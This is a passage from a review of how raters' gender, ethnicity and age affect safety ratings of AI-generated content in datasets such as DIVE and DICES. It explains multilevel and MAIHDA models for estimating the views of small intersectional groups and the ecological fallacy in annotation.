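Rastogi and colleagues studied such intersections with more people in DIVE, the collection with 637 raters in 30 cells. Each of its 1,000 items pairs a prompt with the image that an AI system generated from it. The pairs come from a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead to harmful images. The researchers classed 450 pairs as biased, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violent. They gave priority to pairs on which the contest's reviewers had disagreed, so DIVE contains more borderline cases than everyday use would produce.

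Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers estimated the probability that a random rating from one group would exceed a random rating from another, with ties split equally. A probability of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
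| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The difference between Black and White raters was the largest of any ethnic pair, yet when one Black and one White rater are compared, the White rater's score would still be higher 43% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues report statistically significant effects of all three attributes. Their test compares ratings on the same topic from people who match on the other attributes, but they don't describe adjusting for the fact that each person gave about 50 ratings.

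Adjusting roughly for the illustrative correlation of 0.3 between two ratings by the same person gives standard errors of about 0.013 for gender, 0.020 for ethnicity and 0.016 for age. The gender and ethnic differences are still more than three standard errors from 0.5. The age difference is only a fifth of a standard error from 0.5, so these figures give no reason to think that young and old raters differ in general.

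Age matters more in the Group Association Index results, which the researchers calculated from the higher of each rater's two harm scores. In this table, bold marks values that remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and an asterisk marks values that are significant only before correction.

| | All ages | 18–27 | 28–43 | 44 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **1.12** | **1.39** | **1.30** | 1.06 |
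| White | 1.06* | 1.19* | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| East Asian | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Latine | 0.99 | 1.12* | 1.08 | 0.83 |

The researchers tested 41 groups, each defined by one or two attributes. Twelve were significant at the 5% level before correction, compared with about two expected by chance. Three remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results: all Black raters, Black raters aged 18–27 and Black raters aged 28–43. The indices for Black women (1.12), White women (1.14) and South Asian women (1.15) were not significant after correction, and no combination of gender and age was significant before it.

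The young Black raters stand out because they agreed more with one another (0.326) than Black raters as a whole did (0.26). Both groups' agreement with outsiders was about 0.23. This suggests that Black raters' judgements vary with age, which a single figure for the whole group doesn't show. But the test compares the young group's index of 1.39 with the index of random groups, not with the 1.12 for all Black raters. The young group also has only about 42 people, who together supplied about two ratings per image, so a different 42 might produce a noticeably different figure.

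A group can have an index near 1 and still disagree with other raters. Of all 30 cells, Black men aged 44 and over had the lowest average correlation with the rest, yet the index for Black raters of that age is only 1.06. Their agreement with one another was also low, and the index is high only when members of a group rate similarly. The East Asian group's low index values may be partly due to its mixed membership, since it includes people whom the recruitment platform lists as Middle Eastern.

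The published indices cover groups defined by at most two attributes, so they don't support the paper's statement that groups defined by all three are more cohesive than groups defined by one.

The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and looked for images that usually came out unsafe in one and safe in the other. Panels of South Asian, Latine or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images, about 6% of the 450, that panels from outside the group passed. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels flagged. A company that replaced one small panel with another would therefore keep most of its labels but change some of those on biased images.

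### Values, knowledge and use of the scale

Suppose a Black rater gives a post a 4 and a White rater gives it a 2. They may understand the post in the same way but hold different values, and so disagree about whether it is acceptable. They may have different knowledge, for example if only one of them recognises a coded insult. Or they may agree about how harmful the post is but use the scale differently, so that one person's 4 means the same as the other's 2.

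How a developer would want to respond to a group difference depends on its cause. Adjusting the scores makes sense if the raters use the scale differently, but if they disagree about values, it would erase a real disagreement. If some raters missed an insult, the developer could explain it to them or give more weight to the raters who understood it.

The explanations also predict different patterns. A general preference for high numbers should raise a group's scores on nearly every item. Missing knowledge should affect scores only on posts that need background to interpret, and it can raise or lower them, because background can make a post look worse or more innocent. A difference in values should persist when everyone has the same information, and it should correlate with separately measured beliefs.

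### Members and outsiders

*ModelCitizens* bears most directly on raters' knowledge. Its 828 raters judged 6,822 posts about eight groups. Of these posts, 2,520 were machine-generated statements and 4,302 were versions that placed those statements in an online conversation written by a language model. Raters scored how toxic each post would be to the group it targeted, so members were speaking for their own group, while outsiders had to guess how another group would react.

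Members' and outsiders' labels differed on 27.5% of posts. With only three raters on each side, chance could produce a figure this high. If 70% of each group would call a post toxic, and each side's label was its raters' majority vote, the two labels would differ 34% of the time.

Outsiders gave higher toxicity scores than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. They also often called posts about Jewish people toxic when Jewish raters did not. The researchers suggest that heightened sensitivity towards these groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. For posts about Asians, outsiders instead gave lower scores and more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Overestimates and missed harms were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

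A general tendency among outsiders to choose high numbers can't explain the reversal for posts about Asians. Errors in both directions could come from poor knowledge of how a group would react or from different beliefs about which groups need protection.

The added conversations are a partial test of whether outsiders disagreed only because they lacked context. If so, the conversations should have brought the two sides closer together. They did for posts about Black and Asian people, but disagreement rose for the other six groups. However, the conversations also changed what people were judging, and a few lines of invented discussion can't replace knowing how a community understands a phrase.

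The members were also unrepresentative of their groups in other ways. Nine in ten Jewish raters were men, so an apparent difference between Jewish raters and outsiders might partly be a difference between men and women. About a third of Black raters were LGBTQ+. A design that balances members and outsiders can still leave other identities badly unbalanced.

The researchers also trained copies of one language model on different sets of labels and tested them against members' labels for 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels and 74.9% after training on the two combined. The model trained on the combined labels got only about two fewer posts right than the one trained on members' labels, so this experiment gives little reason to discard the outsiders' labels.

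### Harm to oneself and harm to others

DIVE's two harm questions help to separate how raters use the scale from the other explanations. A rater who prefers high numbers should give higher answers to both, so subtracting one answer from the other removes much of that preference. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Just a strange pic* for the same 637 raters, excluding "unsure" answers. Scores run from 0 to 4.

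| | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Black raters scored harm to themselves 0.39 points higher than White raters did, but harm to others only 0.19 points higher. The differences between women and men follow a similar pattern, at 0.21 and 0.08 points. This suggests that the groups differ in more than their general strictness, which would have produced about the same difference for both kinds of harm. The comparison is imperfect because many ratings were zero and could go no lower, and people may have imagined different "others".

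Wang and colleagues then checked whether women and non-White raters were reacting to images of people like themselves. The gap between harm to others and harm to oneself was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men, and 0.140 points smaller after they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing 200 images that depicted race or nationality barely changed the corresponding difference between White and non-White raters, from 0.071 to 0.074 points. Special knowledge of how images demean one's own group therefore can't account for most of these differences, though it may matter for particular images.

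Every non-Black rater called one image, whose prompt used the n-word, unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe, even though Black raters gave higher harm scores on average. A general preference among Black raters for high scores would predict the opposite. Black raters may have known a use of the word that others did not recognise, or they may have recognised the same use and objected to it less. Each image had only about six Black raters, so their agreement is weak evidence of how Black people in general would judge this one.

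The raters' written comments are only limited evidence on such questions. The researchers invited raters to explain their ratings and analysed 5,372 comments, but they held no interviews, so they couldn't ask anyone to elaborate. A third of the raters wrote no comments, and the 90 who wrote the most supplied at least a third of the total.

The comments show that raters looking at the same image were often judging different things. One prompt asked for a sleeping man covered in red paint. Some raters saw blood, while others relied on the prompt and accepted that it was paint. Some scored the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions concerned the image. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain or as a technical fault. Raters expressed confusion in 168 comments. These differences in interpretation would appear in numerical scores as differences in perceived harm.

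A language model detected moral language in 24.4% of comments but only 7.0% of prompts, and comments about care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm scores. This is consistent with values influencing the scores, but the model identified some categories poorly. In a test on other text, fewer than a third of the passages it labelled as being about purity were about purity. The analysis also doesn't compare the reasons given by different demographic groups, so it can't explain why their scores differ.

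### Does a 3 mean more than a 2?

Mishra and colleagues studied the scale itself, using DIVE and the toxicity collection. They measured whether each step up in a group's scores goes with a greater chance that the reference label is "unsafe" (ordering), and how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones (discrimination). The reference label comes either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from all the raters outside the group.

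In a hypothetical example, trained raters call unsafe 20%, 40% and 60% of the images that one group scores 1, 2 and 3. For another group, the figures are 35%, 35% and 36%, and 90% for images it scores 4. The second group's high scores still identify many unsafe images, but its scores of 1, 2 and 3 are nearly interchangeable as predictors of the trained raters' judgments. A model that treated every step as the same increase in harm would estimate harm incorrectly from the second group's scores.

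In DIVE, cells of Latine and East Asian raters had the poorest ordering when the reference came from trained raters, though their discrimination was similar to other groups'. Cells of Black raters did worst on both measures when the reference came from the rest of the crowd. In the toxicity collection, which has no trained raters for comparison, ordering was poorer among LGBTQ+ raters and those who considered religion important. Raters aged 18–24 did best on the two measures combined.

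These results don't necessarily show that any group uses the scale badly. If Black raters had scored carelessly, their scores should have matched both references poorly, but they were the worst match only for the crowd. They may have seen harms that the guidelines covered and most other raters missed, as Mishra and colleagues suggest. The same reasoning applies to the Latine and East Asian raters, who had the poorest ordering only against the guidelines. A group with unusual values or knowledge will appear to order items poorly when the reference reflects other people's values or knowledge. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting the items that produced a poor result and warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

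### Designs that separate the explanations

None of these studies can fully separate the three explanations, because each compares groups that may differ in all three ways at once. Researchers could test each explanation more directly by changing one factor at a time.

| Design | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose between pairs of items instead of scoring each one | Use of the scale | The groups make the same choices despite giving different scores |
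| Every group also scores a shared set of items that researchers have chosen as benchmarks | Use of the scale | The groups differ by the same amount on the benchmarks |
| A random half of each group reads an explanation of the slur or context | Knowledge | The groups differ less among people who read it |
| Raters answer separate questions about their beliefs | Values | People with the same beliefs give similar ratings, whatever their group |

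Pairwise choices remove a rater's general strictness because it shifts all of their scores equally, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model. Pairwise choices also discard information, since someone who prefers one response to another may consider both unacceptable. Using benchmark items keeps the scores, but it only works if all groups see those items alike. DIVE showed each rater five harmless images, but only to check attention. Items that everyone scores zero also don't show how people use the rest of the scale.

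Sap and colleagues relied on questions about beliefs, which provide weaker evidence because people who hold different beliefs may also differ in what they know. The correlations would be easier to interpret if researchers asked these questions before the rating task and avoided questions that resemble the posts.

Randomly assigning explanations would give the clearest evidence about the role of knowledge, but it requires many raters because the effect is an interaction between group and explanation. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 20 percentage points in how often they call a comment unsafe, and explaining a slur would remove the whole gap. If about half of all ratings are "unsafe", detecting this effect on a single comment with 80% power takes 784 raters. If the explanation removed only half the gap, it would take four times as many. Having each rater judge 20 comments that raise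 the same problem would reduce the 784 to about 263, assuming an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between ratings by the same person.

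## Multilevel models: sharing information between small groups

Explaining a difference between groups takes many raters, and small subgroups rarely have enough. A multilevel model partly compensates by using other groups' ratings to stabilize the estimate for each small group. In this approach, called partial pooling, each estimate moves towards a shared value by an amount that depends on the data.

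### Building the model

Suppose raters score conversations for harm. The simplest multilevel model has a term for each rater and a term for each item:

rating = overall average + rater term + item term + residual

A strict rater has a positive rater term, and an item that most people find harmful has a positive item term. The residual is the part of a single rating that the other terms don't explain. Raters and items are crossed, because each rater judges many items and each item has many raters. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of hatefulness ratings, calls data fully cross-classified when every rater has judged every item, as in the second DICES pool.

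The model assumes that the rater terms follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates the width of that distribution. Terms that share a distribution are called random effects, while a coefficient estimated without a shared distribution is called a fixed effect. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* starts from a model with only rater and item terms, then checks whether adding demographic attributes improves it.

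Those attributes enter next, as main effects. With gender, age and ethnicity in the model, a rater's term measures how far that person departs from what their attributes predict. The last step adds a term for each cell:

rating = overall average + main effects + cell term + rater term + item term + residual

The cell terms also share a normal distribution, with variance τ². Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, for example, form 30 cells. An average and the main effects need 8 coefficients. Estimating every interaction separately would take 22 more, many of them using data from only three or four people. The cell terms add only one parameter to estimate, τ², and the model can then predict how far each of the 30 cells departs from the main effects. If most cells lie close to what the main effects predict, τ² is small and the model pulls every cell term towards zero.

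For yes-or-no ratings, the same sum determines a probability through a logistic or normal curve.

### How much of its difference a group keeps

The strength of the pull follows from a short calculation. To keep it simple, treat each rater's average as one observation. Let ȳ be the average of the n raters in a group, and m the shared value. Raters within a group vary around its true average with variance σ², and the groups' true averages vary around m with variance τ². The estimate keeps a share w of the group's observed departure:

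estimate = m + w(ȳ − m)

Two things can go wrong. Chance error in ȳ enters the estimate multiplied by w, and the estimate loses a share 1 − w of the group's true departure. Averaged over many groups, the squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Suppose σ² = 0.04 and τ² = 0.004. How often a rater says "unsafe" then typically differs from their group's average by 20 percentage points, while group averages typically differ from the shared value by about 6. The table shows results for three group sizes. The last three columns give the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

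| Raters | Share of departure kept | A 20-point departure becomes | Error with no pooling | Error with complete pooling | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 4.6 points | 11.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 points | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 48 | 83% | 16.6 points | 2.9 | 6.3 | 2.6 |

Under these assumptions, a multilevel model would halve the difference between the average of the 10 Indigenous raters in DICES and the overall average, but would barely change the average of the 48 White raters.

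The n in the formula is the number of people. If an analyst left out the rater terms and treated 3,500 ratings from ten people as independent, the group would keep at least 98% of its departure instead of 50%, and the model would provide almost no protection against an unusual set of ten people.

The result also depends heavily on τ². A group of ten raters keeps 20% of its departure when τ² is 0.001 and 80% when τ² is 0.016. The model estimates τ² by comparing the spread of the group averages with the spread that chance alone would produce, which works poorly when there are few groups. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) cites advice to use random effects when there are more than ten groups and they are small.

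The same formula works for individual people, and *PEBS* (2026) uses it to adjust for each rater's habits when training a reward model. Some researchers have instead tried to fill gaps in small samples with answers from language models. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) found in a preregistered comparison that partial pooling gave better estimates than this approach.

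### MAIHDA

Health researchers' standard version of this model for intersectional groups is called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022) set it out as two regressions in *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement*. The first has only an overall average, cell terms and individual residuals. The second adds the main effects, so its cell terms measure how far each cell departs from the sum of its main effects.

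Analysts summarise the two regressions with two percentages. The variance partition coefficient (VPC) comes from the first regression and measures how much of the variation between people lies between cells:

VPC = variance between cells / (variance between cells + variance within cells)

The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the between-cell variance that disappears once the main effects are in the model:

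PCV = (variance between cells before − variance after) / variance before

Any differences between groups that the main effects don't explain are interaction. The PCV is 100% in the first of the two invented tables near the start, where the effects of gender and ethnicity simply add up, and zero in the second, where all the differences come from the interaction. Cells differ by up to 30 points in the first table and 20 in the second, but the VPC is only about 5% and 4% respectively, because people within each cell still give different answers.

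In real data, the main effects usually explain most of the variation between cells. Prior and colleagues studied test results for 90,744 London pupils aged 11 and 71,321 aged 16, divided into 144 cells by age, gender, ethnicity, special educational needs and eligibility for free school meals. Achievement varied substantially between cells, mostly because of additive effects. In *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in the physics scores of 5,955 college students. Cells accounted for about 11% of the variance, and adding main effects cut the variance between cells from 53.8 to 9.2. The formula above gives a PCV of 83%, although the paper reports 78%.

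Evans and colleagues teach the method with a simulated health survey in which shrinkage is strong. The observed averages of its 384 cells, on a measure of blood sugar, range from 23.5 to 53.8, while the predicted averages range only from 34.2 to 48.1. Many of the extreme cells contained few people, so much of their distance from the rest was probably due to chance.

### A test against separate interactions

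Van Dusen and colleagues also tested whether MAIHDA estimates small cells better than a regression with a separate coefficient for every interaction. They simulated scores from 0 to 100 for 20 groups of students, defined by ethnicity, gender and whether a parent had a degree. They took the groups' true averages from the real physics results, so they could measure each method's error exactly. The smallest group was Black women who were the first in their family to go to college.

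| Total students | Average error over all groups: separate interactions | Average error over all groups: MAIHDA | Average size of smallest group | Error for smallest group: separate interactions | Error for smallest group: MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Across the 20 groups and three sample sizes, MAIHDA had a smaller average error than the ordinary regression in 56 of 60 comparisons. In samples of 500, the ordinary regression's error was 4.4 points for a group with 20 members, and MAIHDA had about the same error for a group with five.

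In groups of fewer than ten, MAIHDA's estimates were biased towards the additive prediction. First-generation Black women had a higher true average than the main effects implied, so the model tended to score them too low. For groups with a single member in the samples of 500, estimates averaged 2.9 points too low, but their typical error was still much smaller than the ordinary regression's, at 5.3 points against 15.7. MAIHDA lost its advantage for some groups when data were plentiful. In samples of 5,000, its error for first-generation White Hispanic women, who numbered about 64, was 2.7 points, against 2.3 for the ordinary regression.

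These results probably carry over to raters whose cells differ mainly through main effects, as the simulated students' did. If interactions were larger, pulling cells towards the additive prediction would help less. The ordinary regression used no shrinkage, so the comparison is better evidence for shrinkage in general than for this form of it. Van Dusen and colleagues describe an earlier simulation with 100,000 people in which both methods were highly accurate, as expected when every cell is large. They also pass on a recommendation to use at least 20 cells; τ² is hard to estimate from only a few.

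### Reweighting the cells to match a population

A pool that over-recruits small groups gives good estimates for cells but the wrong average for the population. Poststratification corrects the average by weighting each cell's estimate by its share of the population:

population estimate = sum of (cell's population share × cell's estimate)

In the first invented table, 20% of majority men, 30% of majority women, 40% of minority men and 50% of minority women call an item unsafe. With equal numbers in each cell, the pool's average is 35%. If each majority cell makes up 45% of the population and each minority cell 5%, the population average is 27%.

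Analysts often estimate the cells with a multilevel model and then poststratify. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) distinguishes a version of this method that uses only the cells present in the sample from one that predicts for every cell in the population. The second is more common in practice because it can handle cells with no respondents. For a cell without raters, the model relies on the main effects and sets the cell term to zero, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

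Poststratification assumes that the sampled members of a cell resemble its other members, so it cannot correct for differences between contract raters and other people in the same cell. It also requires the number of people in every combination of attributes. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) names the available population information as a limiting factor.

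Reweighting also does not prevent larger groups from outvoting small ones. A cell with 1% of the population can move the final figure by at most one percentage point, so a company that wants to act on a small group's view has to look at the estimate for that group's cell.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies a simpler form of reweighting to training data by replicating existing labels until the mix of raters matches the population. Models trained on this data to detect offensive language gave probabilities closer to the true frequencies. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data. Replication includes no shrinkage, so like any extra weight it amplifies chance patterns in a small sample.

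### What interactions added in DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the DICES safety ratings. Their data contain 101,286 verdicts from 252 people, collected in three phases. The 104 raters described earlier took part in the third phase. A rater's verdict on a conversation was Unsafe if any of their answers about it was "unsafe", Unsure if none was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure", and Safe otherwise.

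The models treat these verdicts as ranges on a continuous scale of concern. One threshold separates Safe from Unsure, another separates Unsure from Unsafe, and each coefficient moves a rater's position along the scale. The residual is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, which makes these ordered probit models.

| Model | Terms | Expected log predictive density | Conditional R² | Marginal R² |
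|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | rater + conversation | −56,412 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Main effects | ethnicity + gender + age + education + phase + rater + conversation | −47,374 | 0.604 | 0.281 |
| Interactions | ethnicity × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater + conversation | −47,349 | 0.604 | 0.297 |

The multiplication sign means the model includes the main effects and the interactions of ethnicity with each attribute in the brackets. It has no interaction between gender and age and no three-way interactions, so no term is specific to Black women under 28.

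Expected log predictive density measures how well a model predicts ratings it was not fitted to. It is the sum, over all ratings, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict, so higher is better. Adding interactions raised the total by 25, which corresponds to an increase of only about 0.03% in the typical probability of the actual verdict. Homan and colleagues give no standard error for the gain, and they describe the two models as having roughly the same predictive power. Some of the gain may come from interactions between ethnicity and phase, which concern how the data were collected.

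The marginal R², the share of variance on the underlying scale that the named attributes account for, rose from 0.281 to 0.297. The conditional R², which also counts the rater and conversation terms, did not change. Adding the interactions therefore increased the share of variation attributed to groups slightly, but not the total explained.

This is weak evidence that interactions don't matter. Leaving out one rating still leaves hundreds from the same person, and that person's rater term already reflects how strict they are, whatever the reason, so interactions could add little. A better test would leave out all of a rater's answers and predict them from the rater's demographics.

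For the same reason, the improvement of about 9,000 over the null model is far too large to attribute to demographics. Missing data is a likelier explanation. Forty-four raters reported no ethnicity, and if the later models left out their roughly 15,000 ratings, the total would rise simply because it summed fewer negative numbers.

The null model does give a useful estimate of how consistent raters are. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the model's standard deviations in exponentiated form. Converting them back gives a variance of about 0.71 between raters and 0.80 between conversations, and the residual variance is 1. Two ratings by the same person on different conversations therefore correlate at 0.71/2.51 = 0.28 on the underlying scale, close to the 0.3 used for illustration above. The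 correlation between plain yes-or-no ratings would be somewhat lower.

### East Asian and South Asian women

The clearest interactions between gender and ethnicity are for East Asian women (−0.78, 95% interval −1.46 to −0.13) and South Asian women (0.50, 95% interval −0.07 to 1.08). Combining these terms with the other coefficients and the thresholds gives the following approximate chances of an Unsafe verdict for a typical first-phase conversation and raters of average age with a college education.

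| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

Without the interactions, the model's other coefficients would give East Asian women 12% and South Asian women 18%. The interactions are large but uncertain. Varying only the interaction within its interval gives South Asian women anywhere from 16% to 56%. The pool had only 24 East Asian raters of all genders. In the second DICES pool, the nine Asian women agreed with one another unusually rarely, so their low average doesn't represent a shared view.

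Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity affects ratings only in combination with other factors, but their own main-effects model suggests otherwise. Its coefficients in the 2023 version, converted back to the probit scale, are 1.12 for South Asian raters (0.78 to 1.48), 0.82 for Indigenous raters (0.21 to 1.44) and −0.64 for East Asian raters (−1.01 to −0.27). In the interaction model, the coefficient for an ethnic group is close to zero, but it describes only men in the first phase, so it is weak evidence about the group as a whole.

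### Ten Indigenous raters and some empty cells

In the paper's most striking result, Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were reportedly 3.12 times more likely than White raters to call content unsafe (interval 0.79 to 15.71). That estimate comes from a model of the conversations that an expert had graded for severity. The estimate from all the data is 2.64 (interval 0.65 to 15.43).

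These figures are exponentiated probit coefficients, so they are neither odds ratios, as the 2023 version labels them, nor ratios of probabilities. The figure 3.12 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.14. For a rater whose other attributes imply a 20% chance of saying "unsafe", that coefficient would raise the chance to 62%, and the ends of the interval would change it to 14% or 97%.

The result comes from ten Indigenous raters. If their education levels were distributed like those of the rest of the pool, about two of them had no more than a high-school education. The model gives a 94% probability that the effect is positive, which is enough to make it worth checking with more people but doesn't justify the paper's statement that education is "clearly linked" to these raters' judgments.

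There was only one nonbinary rater, so most combinations of ethnicity and nonbinary gender were empty. Their estimated interactions are almost exactly zero, with intervals from about −3.2 to 3.2. These intervals match the prior, the range of values that the analyst treats as plausible before seeing any ratings. On this scale, the range allows nearly any probability of an Unsafe verdict, which is appropriate for cells with no ratings.

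The width of these intervals also suggests that the fitted model differed from the published description. Homan and colleagues report a Student's t prior with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, which would give intervals of about ±8. Intervals of ±3.2 match a scale of 1, which pulls estimates more strongly towards zero.

Although this is a multilevel model, it does not partially pool the cells. Only raters and conversations have terms with a shared, estimated distribution (in some versions, so does each rater's sensitivity to severity). The interactions are fixed effects, each with its own prior, which pulls small cells towards zero by an amount the analyst chose in advance. Even if most interactions turned out to be tiny, the model would not shrink the remaining large ones more strongly. If cell terms replaced the interactions, as in MAIHDA, the amount of shrinkage would be estimated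 from the data.

### When a small group really is different

The shrinkage formula minimises the average error over all groups, but it can increase the error for a particular group. Suppose a group's true average lies a distance d from the shared value. Partial pooling beats the group's own average only if

d² < 2τ² + σ²/n

With the earlier values of σ² and τ², the limit for ten raters is about 11 percentage points. If such a group truly differs by 30 points, its estimate will differ by 15 on average. With three raters, it will differ by only 7. The model always pulls the estimate for a group with unusual views toward everyone else's.

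The model shrinks an exceptional cell most when it is the only exception. If one cell in 30 departs from the additive prediction by 30 points and the others don't depart at all, τ² is only about 0.003. With ten raters, the exceptional cell then keeps about 43% of its difference, or 13 points. If many cells departed this much, τ² would be larger and the model would shrink each of them less.

One response is to shrink towards a better shared value. In the first invented table, the overall average is 35%, but the additive prediction for minority women is 50%. If the observed figure for ten minority women were 60%, a weight of one-half would produce an estimate of 47.5% when shrinking towards the overall average and 55% when shrinking towards the additive prediction. MAIHDA's second regression uses the additive prediction. This works well for a group whose views follow from its main effects,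 but not for one with a large interaction, as the bias for first-generation Black women showed.

Analysts can refine the shared value further. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* recommends using structure within an attribute, so that, for example, estimates for neighbouring age groups influence each other more than estimates for distant ones. This reduced the uncertainty of subgroup estimates, but the paper leaves open how to choose between possible structures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-level Models Using the Survey-Weighted Pseudo-Posterior* (2025) tried a prior that shrinks interactions more strongly when they involve more attributes. In a depression survey, this prior pulled most higher-order interactions towards zero. However, one adjusted version was too unstable to use.

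Another reply is to report intervals, which help readers see how little a small sample can establish but still depend on the model's assumptions. For the group of ten that truly differs by 30 points, the typical interval would run from about 6 to 24 points and exclude the true difference. Printing the group's raw average and number of raters beside the model's estimate would at least let readers see how much the model had adjusted the average.

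Adding raters is the only way to reduce the bias without a better guess about the group. With the same values of σ² and τ², a group of 40 raters keeps 80% of its difference and a group of 90 keeps 90%. Evans and colleagues also warn that MAIHDA handles small cells better than some methods but does not entirely avoid the problem.

If a questionnaire records people who differ under one label, neither more raters nor later modelling can separate them. Le, Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, used MAIHDA to compare the physics scores of 19 Asian subgroups with those of students recorded simply as Asian. The subgroups' predicted averages spanned 15.8 percentage points before the course, and a typical subgroup was 3.9 points from the single Asian category. The category's data came from earlier years than the subgroups', so some of the 3.9-point gap may reflect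 changes over time, but the range among the subgroups still shows how much one label can hide. DICES's Indigenous category has the same weakness.

### Learning about a group from its neighbours

Shrinking towards the additive prediction assumes that other groups with some of the same attributes are a good guide to a small cell. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested a version of this assumption with California census data. They trained a separate neural network on each group, using the same number of people from each, and tested every network on Black women. The scores below are the percentage of the time a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 50.

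| Prediction | Trained on Black women | Trained on White women | Trained on Black men | Trained on White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

The margins of error are one or two points either way. For income, training on any group's data worked about as well as training on Black women's own. For the other two outcomes, training on Black women's data gave the highest score, although the advantage for health coverage is within the margins of error.

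Wang and colleagues then looked for the mixture of data from White women and Black men that best predicted outcomes for Black women, and replaced part of it with data from Black women. This barely improved predictions of health coverage, so the data from the neighbouring groups had been nearly sufficient. It did improve predictions of travel time, which suggests that the data from Black women contained a pattern found in neither neighbouring group. The researchers call these results somewhat noisy and warn that relying too much on neighbouring groups could defeat the purpose of studying intersections.

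The test concerns which features predict an outcome, and its score ignores differences between groups in how common the outcome is. For safety ratings, it would show whether ratings from Black men and White women help predict which conversations Black women object to, but not whether Black women object more often. The test gave a different answer for each of the three census outcomes, so success on one kind of item would not guarantee success on another. It also needs enough ratings from Black women to train on some and check the predictions against others, and a small subgroup may not have enough.

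## How well group membership predicts a person's ratings

An accurate estimate of a group's average rating may still poorly predict any one member's ratings. Assuming otherwise is the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with earlier findings on African American English. White raters may be more likely on average to label the dialect toxic, but that doesn't mean every White rater is.

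Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups score an item for harm from 0 to 100. The first group averages 50 and the second 56, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, so the groups clearly differ on average. Yet a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first only 58% of the time. Someone guessing people's groups from their scores would be right 56% of the time at best. Group membership explains about 2% of the variance, and knowing it reduces the typical error in predicting a person's score from 20.2 points to 20.0.

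A difference this small can still change the majority label. If a score above 53 counts as "unsafe", 44% of the first group and 56% of the second rate the item unsafe, so the two groups' majority labels differ. The groups may therefore not be interchangeable, even when membership explains too little of the variance to predict an individual's ratings well.

### Demographics in eight safety datasets

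In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Arkadiy Saakyan, Charvi Rastogi and Lora Aroyo measured how much demographics explain ratings in eight datasets. These were DIVE, PRISM, D3, CREHate, the first part of DICES, CulturalFrames (stereotypes in images), NLPositionality (hate speech) and Severity (how serious different kinds of harmful content are). They started with a model of rater and item terms, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

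They also tested whether the effects of these attributes vary between cultures. They grouped countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey into cultural zones, then added interactions between a rater's zone and each demographic attribute.

| Dataset | Raters (approx.) | Rater variance explained by demographics | Did demographics significantly improve fit? | p-value for interactions with zone |
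|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 640 | 8.9% | Yes | 0.045 |
| CulturalFrames | 380 | 4.4% | No | 0.129 |
| PRISM | 1,300 | 2.7% | Yes | 0.064 |
| DICES, first part | 120 | 7.4% | Yes | 0.059 |
| NLPositionality | 500 | 10.5% | No | 0.141 |
| D3 | 4,300 | 0.8% | Yes | below 0.001 |
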